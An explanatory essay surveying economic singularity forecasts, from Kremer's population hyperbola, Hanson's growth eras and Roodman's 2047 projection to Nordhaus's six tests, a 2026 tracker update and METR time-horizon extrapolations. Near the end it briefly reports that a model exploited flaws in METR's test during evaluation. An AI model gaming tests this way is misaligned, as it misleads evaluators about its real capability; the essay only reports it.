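2. People multiply until output per person falls to subsistence level. With α at two thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually feeds about 3 per cent more people.
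3. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same however many people use it. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to population, gp, where g is research productivity per person.

By the second step, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is gp/(1 − α). Writing c for g/(1 − α) gives:

dp/dt = cp²

The reciprocal of population shows why this is a hyperbola:

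d(1/p)/dt = −(dp/dt)/p² = −c

The reciprocal of population, 1/p, falls by a constant amount c each year. It reaches zero, and p becomes infinite, after 1/(cp₀) years, where p₀ is the starting population.

Kremer compared population with its subsequent growth over 37 periods, from one million BC to the 1980s. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. Population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent once he gave longer periods more weight. He did not derive a date from this, but his coefficient implies that population, starting from the 5.3 billion people of 1990, would become infinite in about 2026, the same year as in the 1960 article. Starting from the 170 million people of the year 1, it would have become infinite by about 1120. Growth did rise with population, but premodern growth was much slower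 than the coefficient implies.

Kremer's second test compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another around 10,000 BC. Under his model, larger regions should have advanced faster because they could hold more people. By 1500, the order of technological advancement matched the order of size, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out. Kremer put the odds of that ranking arising by chance at 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming, and five cases are too few to separate these causes. The model also predicted a population density for the Americas that was about a sixth of Kremer's estimate of the actual density.

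Kremer did not expect growth to continue to infinity. In his fuller model, population takes time to respond to better technology. As technological progress speeds up, population falls behind, so income per person rises, and richer people eventually have fewer children.

### Johansen and Sornette: 2052

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, studied population and world output since the year 0, along with six share indices. One of these was a version of the Dow Jones that the Foundation for the Study of Cycles, a research group, had extended back to 1790. Their basic curve is:

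x = A + B(T − t)^z

When z is negative, x becomes infinite at T. For output and share prices they fitted the logarithm of the quantity, which makes the rise near T even steeper. They then added waves around the curve, each about 2.8 times shorter than the last as T approaches.

| Data | Curve | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Without waves | 2078 |
| Dow Jones | Without waves | 2068 |
| S&P (US shares) | Without waves | 2067 |
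| Population | With waves | 2056, or 2079 in a second solution |
| Dow Jones | With waves of changing frequency | 2053 |

The headline date of 2052 ± 10 comes from refitting the wavy population curve to eight versions of the data, most of them with a few points removed from one end. Seven versions gave similar dates, but the one that stopped in 1970 did not, so the same method would have given a different date thirty years earlier. The ± 10 shows how far the date moves when a few points change, and is not a probability.

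Johansen and Sornette's abstract gives the same date for world output, but the output data did not determine one. They tried 2040, 2050 and 2060, and the curve fit the data satisfactorily each time. Their Dow Jones fit can be checked directly, because they extrapolated it to 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024.

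Johansen and Sornette regarded infinity as an idealisation that signals an abrupt change of regime, as when water boils. In real systems, friction and finite size round off the peak, so they took the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the transition had begun. They imagined that a severe recession, a balance with nature or the settlement of other planets might follow. This reading is hard to refute, since both faster and slower growth would count as support for it.

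### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divided the same history into eras of exponential growth in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He used 54 estimates of world output covering two million years, most of them from a series by the economist Bradford DeLong.

His first model adds up four exponentials. A fast-growing sector adds little to total output while it is small, but it eventually outgrows the old economy and determines the overall growth rate. His second model has three eras and combines each with the next using the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), in which a larger a makes the transition more sudden.

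| Era | Doubling time, four-era model | Doubling time, three-era model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

No quantity in these models becomes infinite, and the models don't generate another era, so Hanson forecast one by assuming it would resemble the earlier ones. In the three-era model, the farming economy grew about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy grew 144 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

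To date the jump, Hanson assumed that each era lasts until output has doubled about as many times as it did in some earlier era. In the three-era model, industry had already outlasted both farming and hunting by this count, so the jump should have come in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings another way gave 2067 and 2075. He also used the four-era model and treated the evolution of animal brains as an earlier era, which brought the total to ten sample dates between 1963 and 2162, three of them already past when he wrote. He concluded that a jump is likely within a century, which loosely summarizes these dates. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" this.

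Hanson's other work shows how much the forecast date depends on the method. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, he wrote that a jump in growth was possible within about 50 years. In an essay dated the same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he analysed the supply and demand for investment and put the switch to fast growth about 150 years away.

The three-era model also implies that the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of about six years, or growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, a claim that Econlib's *Nonlinear Think* (2004) quotes from Hanson. Growth has since slowed, and output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson preferred the three-era model even though the four-era model had already done better in his own test. Using data only up to 1900, the four-era model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000,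 close to the actual 37-fold, while the three-era model predicted 22-fold.

### Roodman: 2047

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went back to a single accelerating curve but added randomness. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when he put gross world product (GWP) at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion.

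The values he gives for the smooth version of his curve correspond to this formula, in trillions of dollars:

GWP = 30,700/(2047 − t)^1.79

On this curve, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. In the full model, random shocks push GWP up or down at every moment, and their effects carry forward, so a plague or an early invention can shift the rest of history. Roodman simulated thousands of histories from 10,000 BCE. In a sample of twenty, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. The median year of explosion was 1527.

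When the projection starts from actual output in 2019, the median year for an explosion is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 2031 to 2063. That range describes uncertainty about the median, so it does not mean that an explosion has a 95 per cent chance of falling within it. Roodman also calculated a 1 in 10^69 chance that growth would never explode, but this assumes that the form of the equation is right, which is the main thing in doubt.

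Roodman didn't believe output would become infinite, but he thought economists should take the instability behind that projection seriously. Standard growth theory avoids an explosion by treating technological progress as arriving from outside the economy at a steady rate. Roodman showed that growth can accelerate when the economy invests in technology as it does in factories. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 and produce 1 unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and better technology makes each yield twice as much. Investment is then four times larger and triples all four, from 2 to 6, so output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36.

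Real inventions take time to spread, so output cannot become infinite, but it can still become enormous. When Roodman added natural resources that growth depletes to his model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that output tends towards instability in the long run, through either explosion or collapse.

### Guesswork about the distant past

All these projections depend on figures for times when nobody measured output. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that the ancient estimates are largely guesswork. The people who compiled the population figures Kremer used joked, in a passage Roodman quotes, that they hadn't often "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

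DeLong (1998) built his output series on Kremer's population figures, and for the years without income data he inferred output per person from the speed of population growth. According to Hanson (2000), that relation came from the period between roughly 1850 and 1950. The output series before modern times is therefore largely derived from the population series, so Johansen and Sornette's finding that the two agree is weaker support than it appears. DeLong also multiplied growth since 1800 by four to allow for better products, an adjustment Hanson called "somewhat arbitrary" in a draft quoted in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), a mailing-list post.

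Kremer answered that random errors would hide his result instead of creating it. If a population estimate for one century is too low, growth in the next century looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what he found. He also got similar results from three other sets of estimates and from data after 200 BC alone. This is a good defence of the claim that growth has accelerated over the very long run, but it does not help establish the exact shape of the acceleration, which a singularity date depends on. Roodman conceded this in a comment on Garfinkel's post, calling the data "so bad that it's not obvious that fancy math gives us more insight".

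### One curve or several eras

A few separate eras of exponential growth also fit the same figures. Hanson's four exponentials missed the data by 1.8 per cent on average, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The comparison favours his model, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. Roodman replied to arguments of this kind that any curve can be said to fit if its author doesn't specify how large and how persistent the errors may be.

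Roodman's model does specify its errors, and his own test of it favours distinct eras of growth. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913 and again found output above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model now included the earlier surge. Three such results in a row would be very unlikely if the model were right, so the Industrial Revolution looks more like a break from the earlier trend than a fluctuation around it.

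Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that even if past growth came in separate eras, a faster era could still follow. Forecasters would, however, lose their basis for dating it. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, but with separate eras they would have only two or three earlier transitions to generalise from.

### Growth since 1970

Roodman's smooth curve implies output growth of about 6.4 per cent in 2019 and 8.5 per cent in 2026, but actual growth has been about 3 per cent. In his test, all four data points from 1990 onwards fall low in the range of simulations, and he acknowledges that growth over the past half-century has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

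He replies that earlier slowdowns ended in a burst of innovation and that this one may be only a pause. World population, for example, did not grow between 1200 and 1400. But a pause also delays the projected date. On a curve with Roodman's exponent, growth of 3 per cent implies a singularity in 60 years, or about 2086. If growth stays at 3 per cent, that date moves one year later every year.

### The broken loop

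Kremer's theory offers a better explanation of the slowdown than a pause does. Following the economist Charles Jones, he considered a version in which ideas get harder to find as technology advances:

growth rate of technology = gp/A^(1−φ), with φ below 1

If population stays constant, A keeps rising and the growth rate falls. For technology to grow steadily, population must keep growing, and the two rates are related by:

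growth rate of technology = n/(1 − φ)

Here n is the population growth rate. If φ is 0.4, population growth of 1 per cent a year sustains technological growth of about 1.7 per cent a year.

As long as extra output supported a larger population, each advance in technology also raised n, so growth accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. Once richer families chose to have fewer children, output no longer raised n. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change explains both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that models with diminishing returns to research give no reason to expect growth to have sped up since 1880. On this account, Roodman's curve describes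 a feedback loop that no longer operates, so it gives no basis for its date of 2047.

Scott Alexander popularised the idea in his 2019 Slate Star Codex essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. He also suggested, crediting the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI could restart the loop. More wealth used to mean more food, which let people raise more children, some of whom became researchers. If AI can do research, money can buy computers to run more AI researchers, and a richer world would again have more minds looking for ideas.

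Johansen and Sornette showed that technology and capital can become infinite together even if population is fixed and neither would do so alone, provided each drives the other's growth strongly enough. Davidson's report likewise finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. Nordhaus has tested economic data for signs that capital is replacing labour in this way.

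The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that these results are too sensitive to the returns to accumulated inputs. If returns are slightly below 1, growth eventually slows, and if they are slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. The results are that sensitive, but so is a forecast of steady growth, which in such a model requires returns of exactly 1. Returns have to be measured, and data from the age of farming cannot establish whether they are above or below 1 for machines.

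If AI restored the feedback loop between output and ideas, the earlier singularity dates still would not apply. Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052 and Roodman's date of 2047 are based on how quickly more food led to more people and more people produced more ideas. The new loop could begin only once AI can replace human researchers, and its speed would depend on how fast firms can build computers and how much harder ideas have become to find.

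## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

AI could restart the loop between output and ideas only by taking over work that people now do. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, asked which economic statistics would show that this had begun. He circulated a draft in 2015 and a revision in 2017 before publishing *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021). He used "singularity" to mean that information technology and AI cross some boundary, after which improvements "cascade through the economy" and growth rises rapidly. Nordhaus (2017) made this measurable by setting the threshold at economic growth of 20 per cent a year.

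### Why substitution decides the outcome

Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on computing power alone. Nordhaus objected that cheap computing does not necessarily speed up economic growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, yet productivity growth slowed after the 1950s. Consumers still need food, which phones cannot produce, and firms still need labour, energy and materials.

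The effect of cheap computing on the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two things people use when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose the price of information falls by 1 per cent relative to everything else. If the elasticity is 1.25, people use 1.25 per cent more information relative to other things, so its share of their spending rises, but if the elasticity is 0.5, they use only 0.5 per cent more, and its share falls.

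Nordhaus applied this to consumers and to producers. Take an economy with two goods, information and handicrafts, whose productivity grows at rates h₁ and h₂. With an elasticity of σ, spending on information relative to handicrafts grows at the rate:

(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

If σ is 1.25, h₁ is 10 per cent and h₂ is zero, the ratio rises by 2.5 per cent a year. Nordhaus found that computers roughly followed this path after 2000, when they made up about 2 per cent of consumption. At that pace, their share would take more than 150 years to reach half. As information's share of spending rises, growth in total consumption approaches 10 per cent a year, but it cannot go higher because it is an average of the sectors' growth rates. If σ is below 1, spending shifts to handicrafts instead, which holds growth down, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

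American data weakly support Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that the categories with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In Nordhaus's (2015) figures for 1990 to 2013, the relationship had the opposite sign but was too weak to distinguish from chance.

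In production there is no such limit, because firms can use output to make more of the input that is improving. Let Y be output, K capital, L labour and A the effectiveness of capital:

Y = F(AK, L)

growth of Y = α(growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α)(growth of L)

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, AK, rises by 1 per cent. In a competitive economy it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Nordhaus treated all capital as information capital and assumed that A grows at a constant rate h. If the elasticity between capital and labour is exactly 1, α never changes and growth settles at a steady rate. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls towards zero, and output eventually grows no faster than the number of workers. If it is above 1, α rises towards 1 and output becomes proportional to AK. Then:

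growth of Y = h − δ + sce^(ht)

The constant s is the share of output invested, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and the starting conditions determine c. The growth rate now rises exponentially. Output therefore follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing, so Nordhaus needs a threshold growth rate, such as 20 per cent, to date his singularity.

### Faster growth from steady innovation

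Nordhaus simulated the production route with constant labour, growth in A of 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. The table below shows results from his equations under three additional assumptions: capital receives 30 per cent of income at the start, initially grows as fast as output, and wears out at 5 per cent a year.

| Year | Growth of A | Capital's share of income | Growth of capital | Growth of output |
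|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 10% | 44% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 40 | 10% | 61% | 10% | 12% |
| 60 | 10% | 80% | 22% | 25% |
| 70 | 10% | 90% | 36% | 42% |

Output growth in each row is capital's share times the sum of the growth rates of A and capital. In year 0 that is 0.30 × (10 + 4.3), or 4.3 per cent, and in year 60 it is 0.80 × (10 + 22), or about 25 per cent. Growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up, because production relies more and more on the input that is improving and because a faster-growing economy can invest more in that input.

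In Nordhaus's own run, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share reaches about 80 per cent, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages are rising by 200 per cent a year in year 80. With a constant labour force, wages in this model grow 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, as fast as output. Workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero, but the total grows so quickly that they become very rich.

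### The six tests

The published paper proposes six tests of the production route. The results in the table come from the 2017 revision, which has the same six tests, but the figures for the capital-output ratio and information capital come from the 2015 draft. All the data are for the United States.

| Variable | Predicted direction | Measured value | Verdict | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
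| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Near 1, with estimates from 0.48 to 1.27 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive | 2100 ± 20 years |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Down 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative | None |
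| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | About 5% in 1960 and 10% in 2012 | Weakly positive | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity growth outside the information technology industries | Rising, if statistics miss gains from computing | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

The elasticity matters most, and Nordhaus conceded that the data reveal little, if anything, about it. Earlier researchers had put it anywhere from 0.7 to about 1.25. His own estimate for 1948 to 2014 was 1.08 if technology had favoured neither capital nor labour, but 0.66 if he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them. The lower estimates suit his singularity model better because it assumes such a bias, with all progress making capital more effective. Every estimate that allowed for a bias was below 1, although some were not statistically distinguishable from 1.

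Nordhaus gets the date of 2100 by extrapolating capital's share of income from about 40 per cent in 2015 to 80 per cent, the level at which growth passes 20 per cent in his simulation. A straight line is a poor guide even if his model is right. In the worked example above, extending the initial trend puts capital's share at 80 per cent in year 83, but it actually reaches that level in about year 60. If the trend doubled to almost one percentage point a year, his date would move to the late 2050s.

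His measure of capital's share also counts all income other than pay, including housing, depreciation and profits. A company that raises its prices because it has few competitors can therefore increase this share without replacing any workers. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, suggest another ordinary explanation with a model of a competitive economy. In it, automation raises wages while lowering labour's share of income, as long as that share is above the level that would maximise wages. A rising capital share is therefore compatible with a singularity but doesn't distinguish one from earlier kinds of automation.

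Nordhaus took the 80 per cent threshold for information capital from his simulation. But in the simulation the threshold applies to capital's share of income, and all capital is information capital. The model therefore doesn't show how far computers and software must displace buildings and lorries before growth takes off. If information capital's share of all capital kept growing at its 1960–2012 percentage rate, it would reach the 80 per cent threshold in about 2150.

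The last test addresses the suspicion that official statistics miss gains from digital technology. If statisticians underestimate how much computers have improved, an airline that uses them will appear to produce more from the same inputs, so the missing gains should show up in the airline's measured productivity. Nordhaus found no broad acceleration in productivity. Only computer and electronics manufacturing stood out, with productivity growth of 8 per cent a year.

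This check can still miss gains to consumers. Nordhaus estimated that consumers spend about 2.5 per cent of GDP on information technology, and that missing productivity growth of 10 per cent a year there would lower measured growth in the whole economy by 0.025 per cent a year. The last figure should be 0.25 per cent, which is 2.5 per cent of 10 per cent. The corrected figure is substantial, at a quarter of the productivity growth he measured for 2000 to 2014, but far too small to hide growth of 20 per cent a year.

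### From seven tests to six

The 2015 draft had seven tests, of which five were negative and two positive. One was the test of consumer spending, which Nordhaus then still regarded as a possible route to a singularity. The other six concerned production, and he later replaced two of them:

- **Capital goods prices** should fall ever faster relative to wages. They fell by 1.5 per cent a year in the 1990s and by only 0.5 per cent from 2000 to 2012.
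- **Wages** should rise ever faster. Their growth across the economy slowed from 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 per cent from 2000 to 2013.

In the later version, Nordhaus used the elasticity of substitution and the check for unmeasured productivity as replacement tests. The elasticity result is ambiguous, so that version has three negative results, one ambiguous and two weakly positive. The positive results are the same in both versions, and Nordhaus concludes in both that the singularity is at least roughly a century away.

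Dropping the wage test was reasonable, because Nordhaus himself showed that wages need not rise for everyone. If machines can perfectly replace unskilled workers, those workers' wages fall with the price of machines, while skilled workers' wages rise sharply. Average wages could then rise or fall for a long time.

Nordhaus (2021) did not update all the evidence during the long delay before publication. The *Data and Code* he deposited with the paper includes a spreadsheet of capital stocks last modified in June 2014, long before the current boom in AI investment.

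### A failed model or a failed prediction

Hanson, whose growth eras imply a much earlier jump, read the 2015 draft as a test of one model. In *Failed Singularity Model*, he noted that growth in this model accelerates even when the rate of innovation is constant, that four of the six predictions about production had the wrong sign, and that the best estimates put the elasticity below 1. But he pointed out that the model is "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity", and he asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better.

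Nordhaus tested whether capital replaces labour in production, so his results support a narrower conclusion than that no singularity is near. He mentioned models in which research speeds up without limit, but set them aside because productivity had not accelerated and because they ignore diminishing returns to research. Newer growth models with automated research include that mechanism again, and AI could speed up research well before information capital dominated the capital stock.

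One of the failed predictions, a rising capital-output ratio, may not follow from Nordhaus's own model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which updates his tests every month, leaves out the ratio because its direction is ambiguous. The ratio could rise at first if firms accumulate machines before those machines raise output much, but it should eventually fall as each unit of capital produces more. Nordhaus's equations also point to a fall. In year 60 of the worked example, output grows by 25 per cent and capital by 22 per cent, so the ratio is falling. It rises only if capital is measured by its effectiveness, AK, and even then it levels off. Official capital figures adjust for some improvements in quality but not necessarily all, so a slow decline in the measured ratio is little evidence against a singularity.

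A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, compared the tests with Roodman's projected date of 2047. One participant thought Nordhaus's method no more trustworthy than Roodman's, because it uses fairly little data over a short period and assumes much more about the form technological change will take. But they expected the current slow growth to continue for a while, since fast growth tends to follow fast growth, and estimated that this would delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years.

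### Early warnings or late ones

In the opening of the published paper, which a finance blog reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus called his conclusion "tentative" but claimed that the tests can give "early warning signs". Critics reply that economic data would show almost no sign of an AI-driven singularity until it had started, because AI must first become able to replace most labour.

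Nordhaus gave a good example of this problem. Replacing two pilots with one doubles the output per pilot, but replacing the last pilot with a drone makes it infinite. Now suppose a job consists of ten necessary tasks of equal length, and that machines do the automated ones without any labour.

| Tasks automated | Output per worker, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2 |
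| 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 10 | No longer limited by labour |

Until the last step of a job is automated, capital and labour are poor substitutes, and any measured elasticity of substitution between them would be low. After that, machines can do the whole job alone. We therefore can't infer the elasticity once AI can do everything from an estimate based on data from 1948 to 2014, and Nordhaus acknowledged that there is no reason for the elasticity to stay constant.

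Defenders of the tests can point out that, in the same table, automating five of the ten tasks doubles output per worker. If that took ten years, productivity would grow by about 7 per cent a year, which would show clearly in the statistics. Signs of a nearby singularity should therefore appear in the data before it arrives, unless AI goes from doing little to doing almost everything within a few years. The faster automation spreads, the shorter the warning would be. In Nordhaus's simulation the warning lasts for decades, but only because he assumed a constant elasticity and steady progress.

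New tasks could delay the traces further. Nordhaus described a race between machines taking over existing tasks and innovation creating new ones for people, so AI could master every task that existed in 2016 and still leave people with plenty to do. He thought superintelligent machines would eventually outpace the creation of new tasks, because they would do the automating themselves.

Interest rates and investment in computing should rise before output does. Firms must buy computers before they can use them. People who expect to become much richer have less reason to save, so interest rates must rise to persuade them to. The Stanford researchers include both indicators, although they say they prefer direct measures of economic impact to more speculative leading indicators.

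### The tests in 2026

The Stanford tracker follows 12 American indicators, including three of types that Nordhaus proposed. The researchers estimate how much each indicator normally varies, typically using data from 1997 to 2019. They then compare its latest one-year average with the level it had reached by 2010. A value in the top fifth of the expected range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and a value in the top twentieth counts as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

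The table below applies these results to all of Nordhaus's tests of production, including the two he dropped.

| Test | Nordhaus's verdict | Evidence in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | Ambiguous | Left out because timely estimates are unreliable |
| Productivity growth | Negative | Neutral: no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | Weakly positive | Strong: still rising |
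| Capital relative to output | Negative | Left out because the direction is ambiguous |
| Information capital | Weakly positive | Strong for software and research; mild for computing equipment |
| Unmeasured productivity | Negative | Left out for now |
| Capital goods prices (2015) | Negative | No series |
| Wages (2015) | Negative | No series, but probably still negative |

An indicator can count as "strong" evidence just by continuing to rise at its old pace, because the researchers compare it with its level in 2010. Two of the indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, are continuing their historical upward trend, according to the tracker. Even if nothing had changed, about two of the twelve indicators would be in the mild or strong group by chance. Six are there now, but three of those measure overlapping kinds of information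 capital, so the six are not independent.

In Nordhaus's data, information-processing equipment fell from 4.5 per cent of private capital in 1990 to 3.7 per cent in 2012, but the trend has since reversed. The Stanford researchers, who measure it as a share of business equipment, find that it has recovered to levels last seen in the early 2000s. This recovery is a better sign of an AI boom than the rise in software, which began earlier. But it supports the singularity model only if firms are buying more computing because it has become cheaper. The share would also rise if firms competing for scarce chips drove up their price.

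The abandoned test of capital goods prices would have helped to distinguish between those explanations, but only if applied to computing alone. Information capital made up about a tenth of all private capital in 2012, so even if it became 20 per cent cheaper every year while other capital kept its price, capital as a whole would become only about 2 per cent cheaper a year.

The wage result follows from two others. Average hourly pay equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of output, if we adjust both pay and output for the same prices. Labour's share is falling, so wages cannot be growing faster than labour productivity. Productivity shows no break in the Stanford data, so wage growth cannot be explosive either.

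The check for unmeasured gains has no replacement yet, but the Stanford researchers plan to add one based on the value consumers place on free goods. Their *AI Economic Indicators* already include surveys of how much people would want to be paid to give up generative AI. The average amount rose between July 2025 and March 2026, then fell slightly by July 2026. These surveys measure benefits to users, which can be large without any increase in what the economy can produce.

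Interest rates are the most interesting addition because they reflect expectations. Nordhaus's equations imply that real interest rates would rise as growth accelerated, since a unit of capital whose effectiveness rises by 10 per cent a year earns an ever higher return, although he wrote that rates would fall to zero. The Stanford researchers also expect rates to rise. They rated the ten-year real rate neutral in an earlier edition of the tracker and mild in July. Heavy government borrowing could also raise rates, so a rise is weak evidence on its own.

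Taken together, the indicators fit Nordhaus's model worse than the count of mild and strong results suggests. In his simulation, growth rises along with capital's share. In the worked example, growth rises from 4.3 to 6.8 per cent as that share rises by 14 percentage points. In the United States, capital's share has been rising since about 2000, but growth in output and productivity has not risen with it. Higher profits or ordinary automation would explain this pattern more easily than the start of his singularity would.

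## Dates drawn from measured AI progress

Economic statistics might show an AI-driven singularity only after it had begun. Tests of AI systems should show acceleration sooner, so many forecasters now use them to estimate a date. Most start from METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's January 2026 set contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work and timed them. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time, and the system's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, though the system usually finishes them several times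 faster than a person.

The horizon is an average over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of these tasks, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) then enlarged the task set and recalculated the doubling times.

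| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks alone shortened the most recent doubling time by almost a fifth, because the new set lowered the horizons of old systems such as GPT-4 and raised those of recent ones such as GPT-5. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated some recent horizons by up to about a fifth, so the 89-day doubling time is probably a little too short.

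The table below shows the threshold dates these rates imply. The calculations start from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and use a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Horizon reached | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2027 | Early 2027 |
| One working year | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 | Late 2027 |
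| Ten working years | Spring 2032 | Early 2030 | Autumn 2028 |

The choice of period alone moves the date for a one-year horizon by two and a half years.

Newer systems could show which rate is right, but METR has been running out of tasks they fail, which it needs to locate their horizons. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, but Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The three doubling times in the table imply horizons between 7 and 9.5 hours for that month, so the result is compatible with all of them.

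In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test.

METR published a new version of its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. It also added tasks that require judgement, on which AI systems did worse. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A single time horizon for software tasks may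 therefore describe coding ability far better than research ability.

### A faster exponential or a hyperbola

The shrinking doubling times in METR's table look like hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the current doubling takes T days and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, all the remaining doublings fit into:

T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T/α

If the horizon's first doubling takes 89 days (T) and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before (α), the horizon becomes infinite in 2.4 years. If α is 5 per cent, this takes 4.9 years, and if α is zero, it never happens. METR's table isn't enough to determine α, because its three periods overlap and would show the same pattern if the horizon had switched once, in about 2024, from a slow exponential to a faster one.

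The acceleration is probably real. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks might explain a fast rise through that range, but the horizon rose faster after passing it. The horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling every six months across most of the range. It then grew from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling in less than four months. Each of these rates rests on two noisy measurements.

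There is less sign that doubling times have kept shrinking since then. Newsroom America describes the growth METR found in its November update as still exponential, which would mean a constant doubling time.

Growth also looks steady on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The research institute Epoch AI, which produces the index, estimates that the best score has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score in September 2026, at 166.

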